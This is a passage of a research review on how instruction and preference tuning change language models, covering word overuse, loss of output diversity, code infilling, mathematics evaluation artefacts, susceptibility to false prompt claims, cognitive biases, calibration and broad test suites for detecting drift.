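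### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose the 52.4% is real. It seems far too small to produce an 80-fold increase in a word, but optimisation can magnify it enormously. The InstructGPT objective, reward minus β times the log-ratio, has an exact solution. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, a model trained all the way to the optimum has

p(A) / p(B) = [p₀(A) / p₀(B)] · exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / β]

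Reward models normally treat the difference in reward between A and B as the log-odds that raters prefer A. A preference of 52.4% then gives a difference of ln(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. With OpenAI's default β of 0.02, optimal training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.096/0.02), about 120. With a β of 0.1, the factor is only 2.6. These figures describe the optimum and don't predict how often a word will appear, because real training stops earlier and reward models are noisy. Mentions of goblins needed less amplification because OpenAI had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them.

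Models can start overusing a word during instruction tuning, before any preference tuning. When Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, told 105 models to pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Parikh looked for the origin in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a checkpoint after every training stage. The base model never gave the word in 199 answers. After instruction tuning, "serendipity" was the most common answer, at 14%. Preference tuning then cut it to 7%, and reinforcement learning to 2%. Only 395 of the 2.15 million instruction examples contain the word.

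Models also overuse certain words in stories. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) examined 20,000 stories written by four models from different developers and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. In OLMo 3's post-training data, only about 4% of stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was higher in the preference data (8.0%) and the reinforcement-learning data (10.9%) than in the instruction data (3.0%), so Hamilton and Mimno suspect that the later training stages are responsible. However, most of these stories were in the instruction data, and the study did not test the checkpoints between stages. It also remains unexplained why the models use "Elias" more than any other character name.

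Studying open models may not show where a commercial model's overused phrases come from, either. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin "not X, but…" construction in the output of 12 open checkpoints and a group of commercial models. The commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human text. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times, so there was little overuse to trace in them.

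Tuned models overuse a small part of their vocabulary, but most of it remains available. Across matched pairs, *Lost in Sampling* (2026) found that the average share of words a model could produce under ordinary sampling settings fell only from 0.740 to 0.728 after tuning.

### Measuring variety

A model can avoid every overused word and still give everyone the same answer. Researchers measure how varied a model's answers are by sampling many responses to one prompt and comparing them. The result depends a good deal on what they count as different.

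One approach counts distinct phrases. It divides the number of different word sequences in the responses by the number to expect in text of that length. Another converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the distance between pairs:

embedding distance = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses

Embedding distance is close to 0 when responses have the same meaning. If 50 metaphors for time all call it a river, in 50 different wordings, the phrase count will be high and the embedding distance low. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found this pattern on a set of creative-writing prompts. The reasoning version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 0.80 for distinct phrases, up from 0.23 for its base model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.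 Someone who only counted phrases would conclude that tuning had made the stories more varied.

A third approach uses conditional surprise. A separate base model reads the responses one after another, and if the earlier ones help it predict the last, they must have something in common. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, define the score as

D = C · aₙ, where C = 2^(−h)

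Here aₙ is the surprise at the last response after reading all the others, in bits per byte, and h is the average surprise at each response read alone. The factor C is meant to keep random noise, which is always surprising, from counting as variety. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the score fell from 0.481 in the base model to 0.329 after instruction tuning, 0.286 after preference tuning and 0.281 after reinforcement learning.

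The score can also fall because the writing is blander, even when no two responses are alike. If the responses had nothing in common, aₙ would equal h and the score would be h · 2^(−h), which is 0.50 for text at 1 bit per byte and 0.35 for text at half a bit per byte. But Khoriaty and colleagues found that phrase counts and embedding distance agreed with their score on the same responses, so blandness is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Their score did somewhat worse than an embedding method on sets of responses with known high or low variety.

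### Which stage removes the variety

Karouzos and colleagues ran the most detailed stage-by-stage study. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks from three versions of OLMo 3 7B: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They compared only the final answers from Think, not its reasoning. The figures below show the change in embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's distance.

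| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both full versions lose about the same amount in the end, but Think loses nearly all of it in the first stage. The averages conceal large differences between tasks, as the distances themselves show:

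| Task | Base | Instruct, after instruction tuning | Instruct, after preference tuning | Think, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing stories | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.240 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Contested questions of value | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.100 |
| General instructions | 0.319 | 0.170 | 0.120 | 0.141 |

For Instruct, preference tuning caused most of the loss of variety in news summaries. It caused relatively little on questions of value, where instruction tuning had already removed about two thirds of the variety.

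Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to who wrote the training responses. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote all the example responses for Think, while those for Instruct came from a wider set of sources, including several GPT models. The instruction-tuning loss is lowest when a model reproduces the distribution of its training responses, so a model trained on responses from two similar models will end up with their narrow range. Preference tuning then has little variety left to remove. The comparison is complicated because Instruct's instruction tuning started from the Think checkpoint, after Think's own instruction tuning. The −38 is therefore the net result of a steep loss and a partial recovery, in which a median of 40% of the lost variety came back. That recovery is good evidence that the same method can widen a model's answers when the data change.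 But the new data also dropped the reasoning traces and added examples of calling software tools, so the number of sources isn't the only possible cause.

The preference data for OLMo 3 have narrow origins too. In half of the pairs, the preferred answer comes from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from a much smaller model, according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026). No judge compares the two answers, so whatever the larger model habitually does becomes the preferred behaviour. In the same study, models chose from lists of brands. Preference tuning raised the share of answers naming the favoured brand from 46% to 61% in OLMo 3.1 32B, whereas instruction tuning had not raised it.

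Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the data matter less than this, because instruction tuning mostly reveals preferences the base model already had. They tuned a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on other subjects, and it still favoured certain images for time, nostalgia, doubt and language. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added image was already the model's most common, its share of the answers rose to between 48% and 92%. When it was the sixth most common, it reached 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt food images such as "time is a sandwich".

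Fortier and colleagues conclude that training data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up weakens this conclusion, because five to seven copies of the sandwich were enough for the model to learn it, and a dataset with millions of examples can easily repeat a pattern that often. Still, Parikh found something similar with one-word answers. Given the half-dozen or so most popular answers in a category, OLMo 3.1 32B's base model already ranked the overall favourite first in 68% of categories. Instruction tuning left that figure unchanged but raised the favourite's share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58. The two views are compatible if the base model largely determines which answer is most likely and the tuning data determine by how much.

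Variety also shrinks within a single answer. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue stories from *The New Yorker* and measured how unevenly each continuation moved from topic to topic. Human writers stay on one topic for a while, then jump to another. The base model's continuations were already 8% less uneven than the originals, and the gap grew to 15% after instruction tuning and 22% by the final stage. Some of the flatness that readers notice therefore predates tuning, and a base model's output can't substitute for human writing.

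### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

A school mathematics problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so a model's answers become less varied as it improves, and this loss of variety is harmless. OLMo 3's base model solved 56% of such problems at the first attempt and the Think version solved 93%, so some of the lost variety must come from making fewer errors.

To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance both over all 16 responses and over the correct ones only. If tuning had only removed mistakes, the distance between correct responses would hardly have changed. On prompts with explicit formatting rules, 83% of the fall in distance remained when only correct responses were counted. The figure was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. Removing mistakes therefore explains most of the fall on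 these programming problems, but little of it on prompts with formatting rules. The comparison is imperfect because it needs at least two correct responses to a problem, and the base model produces that many on fewer problems, probably the easier ones.

When a question has many correct answers, less variety doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy. Any tree is a correct reply to "Name a tree", but 95% of the models' answers in Parikh's survey were "oak", compared with 31% of people's first responses in an older study of American students. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the spread of one-word answers shrank from the equivalent of about nine equally likely choices in the base model to two and a half after instruction tuning, and to two by the end of training. Part of the first drop came from the model learning to answer the question at all, but that can't explain the second drop.

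Tuning can make stories better but less varied. An AI judge preferred the tuned OLMo 3 models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although they were 63% less varied. Tuning therefore helps someone who wants one story but may not help someone who wants 20 different ones.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the narrowing comes from the reasoning that Think writes before it answers. They report that switching the reasoning off did not restore the variety. That is right for most tasks, but in their detailed results the embedding distance on summaries of forum posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Summaries also got much worse without the reasoning, so the extra variety may just be errors returning.

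The loss of variety makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common one. On the school mathematics problems, this kind of voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4, since 16 nearly identical solutions add almost no information. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the samples tended to contain the same misconception.

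## Changes in task performance and judgement

Instruction tuning makes a model's answers less varied, which someone who asks for only one answer may never notice. It can also change whether that answer is correct, how much the model relies on information in the prompt, which of several options it picks and how confident it is. Researchers have measured all four effects on matched pairs, and some of the largest depend heavily on the test method.

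### Filling gaps in code

Programmers mainly use code models by describing what they want in words or by letting the model suggest code as they type. Suggestions often require infilling, in which the model sees the code before and after a gap and has to write only the missing part. For example, if the first line of a function adds up a list and the third returns a variable called "mean", the missing second line has to divide the total by the length of the list and store the result in "mean". Base code models learn infilling in pretraining, from files with a piece removed and special markers around the gap.

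*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* compared base and tuned versions of two model families on three infilling tests and two completion tests. In the completion tests, comments in the code describe what the model must write. The table shows the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. Scores are percentages of problems solved, and the last two columns count the problems that only one version solved.

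| Test | Problems | Base score | Tuned score | Only base solved | Only tuned solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Infilling | 1,033 | 73.3 | 54.9 | 200 | 10 |
| SAFIM (infilling) | 17,720 | 62.9 | 55.3 | 2,292 | 952 |
| ClassEval infilling | 2,557 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 138 | 45 |
| ClassEval completion | 396 | 36.1 | 63.6 | 13 | 128 |
| BigCodeBench completion | 1,140 | 51.8 | 57.5 | 62 | 123 |

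Tuning made the model worse at infilling and better at completion. The other Qwen sizes mostly changed in the same directions, although the smallest model improved on two of the infilling tests. The researchers did not test base models on problems phrased as chat instructions, so their results show a gain in working from a written description, but not how much tuning improves instruction-following.

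An average score can't show how many individual results changed. The researchers therefore took the number of problems that only the base model solved (b) and the number that only the tuned model solved (c), and applied McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The formula leaves out problems that both versions solved or that neither did, because they don't show which version is better. If the two were equally good, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20. On HumanEval Infilling, the counts of 200 and 10 give a χ² of 170. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on SAFIM, the counts of 1,696 and 1,805 give a χ² of only 3.3. The average score there moved by 0.6 points, even though about one problem in five went from solved to unsolved or the other way.

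The χ² test measures only whether gains and losses balance, so a small value does not show that base and tuned outputs overlap more. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* nevertheless treats weak results for the larger DeepSeek-Coder models as a sign of greater overlap. The total number of gains and losses, b + c, is a better guide to overlap, but it needs a baseline, such as the number of results that change between two tuning runs with different random seeds.

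The counts can also be used to check the averages, because (c − b) divided by the number of problems should equal the change in score. For the 14-billion Qwen model on HumanEval Infilling, (10 − 200)/1,033 gives a fall of 18.4 points, which matches the reported change. For the 1.3-billion DeepSeek-Coder on the same test, the reported score falls from 62.0 to 24.1, but the counts imply a rise of 5.3 points, from (103 − 48)/1,033. The scores and the counts can't both be right, so it is best to set aside the DeepSeek results on this test.

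Some of the loss in infilling performance comes from models not stopping in time. Two of the researchers sorted samples of 50 failures by hand. On HumanEval Infilling, unnecessary code accounted for 10% of the failures of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and 48% of the tuned version's. An extra line can break the program even when the line before it is correct. Nobody rescored the answers with the extra code removed, so it is unclear how often the tuned model had written the correct line.

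The researchers also tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model themselves, on 185,000 public examples, and tested 12 checkpoints. The SAFIM score started at 48.0, ranged from 37.4 to 50.9 and ended at 45.3, so tuning could appear to help or hurt depending on the checkpoint. On BigCodeBench, their version fell from 39.7 to 27.9, whereas Qwen's own tuned model of that size had risen to 46.5. Whether a skill improves therefore depends on the tuning recipe as well as the task.

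### Lost ability or unfamiliar format?

Falls in mathematics scores can be much larger. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight matched pairs on the school problems in GSM8K, with and without eight worked examples in the prompt. These are the scores of four pairs:

| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
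|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |

Without examples, the tuned Llama model scored 32.67 points below its base model. With eight example problems, the gap was 3.86 points. Eight problems are far too few to reteach a model school arithmetic, so most of the ability must have survived tuning. Also without examples, the tuned Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 17 points below the tuned Qwen3-0.6B, which is more than a thousand times smaller. That gap is hard to explain by a difference in mathematical ability.

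The test conditions differed between base and tuned models. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. For base models, the researchers started each attempt with a different first token, and a small language model then picked out the final answer. Tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which makes 20 attempts nearly identical. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

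1 − (1 − p)²⁰

If a model solves a problem 15% of the time, at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed 96% of the time, whereas 20 copies of one attempt would still succeed only 15% of the time. The sampling therefore favoured the base models throughout. It can't explain why examples helped the tuned models so much, because those models sampled the same way with and without examples. A likelier reason is that the tuned models had trouble with the required format, though Munjal and colleagues did not test this separately.

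Grading can also create a gap. On Math-500, a harder set of problems, one automatic grader scored the tuned Qwen3-14B 10.8 points below its base model, while another scored it 0.8 points below. Researchers checking answers by hand found that the second grader had marked a correct "one quarter" wrong because of the typesetting command the model used. Both graders marked a bare "C" wrong where the answer key had the letter in brackets.

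To find out whether a lower score means a lost ability, one can test the base and tuned models with and without worked examples, let both answer in free text, and give them the same number of attempts and the same sampling settings. Grading the answers in two ways and reading some of the failures also helps. If the tuned model catches up under these fairer conditions, it still has the ability, and tuning has changed when the model uses it. In an early example, instruction tuning lowered InstructGPT's scores on DROP only when the prompt had no worked examples. A gap that persists makes a real loss more likely but doesn't prove it, because another prompt might still close the gap.

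On MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations, the gap persisted. The tuned Llama3-70B trailed its base model by 6.8 points without an example and by 19.1 points with one. This may be a real loss, but the unequal sampling could also produce it, because 20 varied attempts help most when answers are easy to guess, as small whole-number risk scores are.

Even a mere change in response to format can matter in practice, since most people type a question without worked examples.

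### Trust in the prompt

In most tests, instruction tuning makes a model less likely to follow a prompt that contradicts what it learned in training. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Each prompt gave a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and then repeated the sentence without its last word. In a second version, a short passage supported the claim with invented details, such as Messi's selection by an NBA team. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model followed the false claim.

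| Model | Terse, base | Terse, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

Tuning made all three models much more likely to reject a bare false statement, but did little to stop them accepting a coherent false passage. This fits an earlier result, cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. Coherence may not be what persuades them, though, because the passages also repeated the false answer three to five times. Testing a passage that repeats the bare statement as often, without the invented details, would separate the two explanations.

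The base models' high rates on terse statements may partly reflect copying. In ordinary text, a sentence that starts like the previous one often ends like it too, so a base model that writes "basketball" may only be repeating the earlier sentence. Some of the apparent new scepticism after tuning could therefore be a weaker tendency to copy.

Pandere and colleagues then examined whether tuning had rewired the part of the network that settles such conflicts or had only gated it, keeping the same components but changing their strength. These components are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current position. Some, called context heads, push the model towards the answer in the prompt, and others, called memory heads, push it towards the answer from training. The researchers scored each head by how much a small change in its output shifted the choice, then compared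 the ten most influential heads before and after tuning. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, so nine shared heads give 9/11, or 0.82. The three pairs scored between 0.67 and 0.82, far above what random lists would score.

Disabling the five strongest context heads cut the rate of following terse false statements by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 points in the tuned models, which started from lower rates. Disabling random heads in the same layers made almost no difference on average.

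This is good evidence that the same heads matter after tuning, but the evidence for what changed is weaker. The most important connections between components overlapped less than the heads did (0.39 to 0.61), and the heads' average balance between context and memory barely changed, even though the models followed terse claims 41 to 50 points less often. Some of the change may therefore have happened earlier in the network, in the signals that reach these heads. The models were also small, ran without their usual chat templates, and were tested mostly on statements about which sport an athlete plays.

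Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested a wider range of wordings. They expressed 3,462 false beliefs in 19 ways each, for example as a command to remember something, an appeal to authority or a report of what somebody's brother believes. The model then answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. They counted it as following the prompt only if it said no to the true answer and yes to the false one, so a model that says yes to everything would not count. They excluded facts that a model did not already know.

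Most tuned models followed the false belief less often than their base models, or about equally often. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version agreed 18.1% more than its base model. The cause is unknown. Du and colleagues suggest that tuning rewards attention to instructions in the prompt, but this would predict more agreement in every family, which is the opposite of their main result. The exception does not seem to apply to all Qwen models, since the tuned Qwen-2.5-3B followed terse claims much less than its base model. Anyone relying on this resistance would need to measure it for their particular model.

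Across the models, the most persuasive prompts used commands, formal language, appeals to authority or the tone that adults use with children. Hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief worked less well, which is reasonable, since the other person may be wrong. All these prompts state the claim before the model has answered. Insisting on a false claim during a conversation is a different kind of pressure, and the effect of tuning on how models respond to it depends on their size.

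### Where cognitive biases come from

Tuning can also affect how a model chooses between options. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested models for three biases known from experiments on people. In the certainty effect, people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. But given a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000, they tend to pick the second, which is worth more on average. In belief bias, people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In the decoy effect, an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse version of it is added to the choices.

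The bias score is the share of choices in the expected direction when the question contains the trigger, minus the share in a control version without it. If a model picks the sure money 90% of the time with the trigger and the matching option 70% of the time in the control, the score is 0.20. A negative score means a shift in the opposite direction from the human bias.

| Bias | GPT-3 | Tuned GPT-3.5 | T5 | Flan-T5 | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
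|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Decoy, dearer option | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy, cheaper option | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The tuned models scored higher on the certainty and belief biases in every model family, but the results for the decoy bias were mixed. The researchers concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies these biases, but did not determine where they come from.

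The way these biases were measured makes it hard to tell whether instruction tuning introduced them or amplified them. The researchers read a tuned model's choice from its generated text, but they read a base model's choice from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, because it tended to write more questions instead of choosing. A base model can also score near zero because it isn't really doing the task. In the decoy test, for example, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever that option was. When the researchers gave base models a few worked examples of unrelated choices, most scores stayed low, but Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of its tuned version. Mistral's bias was therefore already in the base model and appeared once the format was familiar.

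In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether biases come from the base model or the instruction data. They used T5-11B, originally tuned on Flan, and OLMo-7B, originally tuned on Tulu-2. Because each base model is normally paired with its own dataset, either could explain a difference between the finished models. The researchers therefore tuned both models on both datasets, with three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

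If biases come mainly from instruction data, T5 tuned on Flan should resemble OLMo tuned on Flan. If they come mainly from pretraining, it should resemble T5 tuned on Tulu-2. To compare whole patterns, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and grouped the points by base model or by dataset. They judged a grouping by its silhouette score, which is the average over all models of

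(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a model's average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to the other group. A score near 1 means well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means no separation.

| Grouping | Silhouette | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
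| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The base model matters more than the instruction data. Models from different bases were 12% further apart than models from the same base, whereas different instruction data added only 4%. The direction of individual biases also followed the base model. On two biases, the original tuning had pushed OLMo below zero and T5 above it, and most of the models with swapped data kept the same direction. But the silhouette score is low (0.104), so the groups are loose and much of the variation has other causes, including the random seed.

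The researchers tuned only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, which might have kept each model close to its base. But models that others had fully tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral on two datasets showed the same grouping, so LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation. "Pretraining" is a broad label here because T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture and size, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these from those of the pretraining text.

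The experiment also contradicts the 2023 finding less than it may seem to, because the grouping compares tuned models only with one another. If tuning raised every bias by the same amount whatever the instruction data, the tuned models would still group by base model. Both results could hold if tuning brings biases out and the base model largely determines which ones appear and in which direction. Fortier and colleagues found something similar for metaphors. Changing the instruction data is therefore unlikely to remove these biases on its own, although the experiment swapped two general-purpose datasets and didn't test data designed to remove them.

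### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Confidence can be implied, in the probability the model gives to its answer, or stated in words or numbers. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

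Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The 60%-confidence answers are calibrated, because 60% of them are right. The 90%-confidence answers are only 75% accurate, a gap of 0.15, and they make up 0.6 of the total, so the overall calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 9 points.

Recent studies agree that a model's implied confidence becomes a less reliable guide to whether its answers are correct after instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six matched pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. It ran the tuned models with and without the chat template to separate the effect of training from that of the prompt. The average calibration error was 6.2 points for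 the base models, 19.3 for the tuned models without the template and 22.0 with it, so most of the increase came from tuning. Accuracy still rose in every pair.

The evidence on stated confidence seems to conflict. In the same study, tuned models did worse than their base models. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested three pairs of base and tuned models on three question sets. After tuning, implied calibration worsened in all nine comparisons, but stated calibration improved in six. The detailed percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, the only pair that both studies tested, suggest why.

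| Question set | Base accuracy | Base stated confidence | Base ECE | Tuned accuracy | Tuned stated confidence | Tuned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2 | 49.2 | 33.0 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 8.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8 | 46.8 | 24.0 | 75.9 | 91.1 | 15.9 |
| MMLU | 64.1 | 48.2 | 16.6 | 68.4 | 91.8 | 23.7 |

The base model's stated confidence averaged a little under 50% on every question set and the tuned model's averaged about 91%, regardless of how difficult the questions were. The tuned model looks better calibrated than the base model on ARC-Easy, where its accuracy is close to 90%, and worse on MMLU, where its accuracy is lower. Calibration error can therefore fall after tuning just because a roughly constant confidence happens to be close to the model's accuracy on that test.

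The measured error also depends on which answers the model is asked about. Proskurina and colleagues asked for the model's confidence only in the answer it had picked. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, three of which are wrong, so in practice their method tests whether a model can recognise a wrong answer it is shown. A model that always gave 90% confidence would have an error of 65 points under this method, and the tuned Llama 3.1 8B had an error of 64.9 without the chat template.

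The researchers also found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Moving the same answer from the assistant's turn to the user's lowered confidence by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. It also improved calibration, so presenting a model's answer as someone else's is a simple way to get a less overconfident assessment of it.

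Tuned models are also overconfident on questions without answer options. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured confidence on TriviaQA's trivia questions as the average probability of the tokens in a model's answer. Tuned models from three families were more overconfident than their base models, and in OLMo 2 every stage of post-training worsened calibration. The loss of variety described above probably contributes, because a model that concentrates its probability on fewer answers becomes more confident in them whether or not they are right.

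It is a little surprising that instruction tuning alone harmed calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that models will be well calibrated after pretraining or instruction tuning, because both reward a model for matching the probabilities in its training data. The paper offers no such guarantee after preference tuning or reinforcement learning. But its prediction covers only questions like those in the training data, and it concerns the probabilities of whole meanings, not of individual tokens. The OLMo result therefore doesn't refute the prediction, but it does limit how widely the prediction applies in practice.

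The information needed for good calibration seems to survive instruction tuning. When Tan and colleagues used the base model to score the tuned model's answers, the calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 17.3 to 3.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 34.1 to 11.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained a linear map from the tuned model's final internal states to the base model's, without using information about which answers were correct. With this map, they needed only the base model's output layer to reduce Llama's error to 3.9 points. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that internal directions that control confidence in base models also worked in their tuned versions. The repair was incomplete on harder questions. Llama's error on Natural Questions, a set drawn from real searches, fell from 45.3 to 24.6 points, which is still too high for most uses.

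Developers may miss the problem because they seldom measure it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that some benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. Guessing can't lower a model's score on these benchmarks, so developers who choose models by score will tend to choose ones that guess confidently.

### Losses, improvements and changes that depend on the use

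The decline in implied calibration hurts anyone who uses a model's probabilities to decide which answers to check, and it has no benefit of its own. Stronger cognitive biases are also harmful, at least when people want help with a decision. Scoring higher on exams and completing code better from a written description are improvements.

Weaker infilling matters in a code editor but not in a chat window, and a developer can avoid it by keeping the base model for the editor. The mathematics results show that a tuned model may need examples or a less demanding format to perform as well as it can, but they don't establish a loss of ability.

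Resistance to terse claims helps when someone has planted a false sentence in a document. But it could do harm in a system that looks up current facts and passes them to the model in one line, because a correct update can contradict what the model learned in training. These studies used only false claims, so they did not measure how often tuned models reject true corrections.

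## Finding changes nobody thought to test for

Most of the tests described so far looked for a change that someone already suspected. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins because a researcher had noticed a few, and the studies of infilling, calibration and bias each set out to measure one thing. Other methods depend less on knowing what to look for. They range from very broad test suites to asking a tuned model how it has changed, but all of them still limit the search in some way.

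### Broad test suites

The simplest approach is to test as much as possible. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, combined 28 existing benchmarks into a suite of about 19,300 test items and sorted the measures into three groups:

- **Can:** what a model is able to do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning or working in several languages.
- **Will:** what it does by default, including when it refuses and how long its answers are.
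- **How:** whether it carries out a task under a protocol, for example by producing valid JSON, calling software tools or keeping to instructions from earlier in a conversation.

The division separates problems that a single score would mix, such as weak mathematics and broken JSON.

The suite reports each result relative to the model before the new training:

relative deviation = (score after − score before) / score before

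A fall of less than 1% counts as no forgetting, up to 5% as minor, up to 10% as moderate, up to 20% as major, and anything larger as catastrophic.

Thede and colleagues further trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on a mixture of general and legal or medical data. All seven were already assistants, so the results apply to a second round of tuning, not the step from base model to assistant. Instruction tuning caused the most drift. With the amount of data, the mix of subjects and the learning rate held equal, it lowered scores by 12.66%, compared with 2.71% for DPO. In the main experiments, DPO improved scores on a legal benchmark by more than instruction tuning did in five of the seven models, so its smaller drift was not simply a result of teaching the models less. The drift showed no consistent dependence on model size.

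After further training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. A developer who ran only the two popular benchmarks, for general knowledge and instruction following, would have missed the drop.

The suite grades each fall as a percentage of the starting score, so models that start high look more stable. A loss of five points is a moderate fall (5.6%) from a score of 90 and a major one (12.5%) from a score of 40. The suite scores faithfulness as one minus the hallucination rate, so if hallucinations doubled from 2% to 4%, the score would drop from 98 to 96, which counts as minor. The bands cover only falls, so answers that became 40% longer would count as no forgetting.

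Some large falls may be improvements. After legal instruction tuning, the Gemma models' willingness to respond to incomplete prompts fell by 54.9%. These prompts had been cut off before the question, so a model that declines to respond is arguably behaving well.

### Comparing answers without a list

However broad a suite is, it contains only what its designers thought of, and none of the 28 benchmarks counts goblins. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, started from the answers instead. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users and had a language model describe the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model turned each group into a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". A judge model then checked the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts, which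 gave two numbers for each:

frequency = pairs where the hypothesis applies / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it identifies the right model / pairs where it applies

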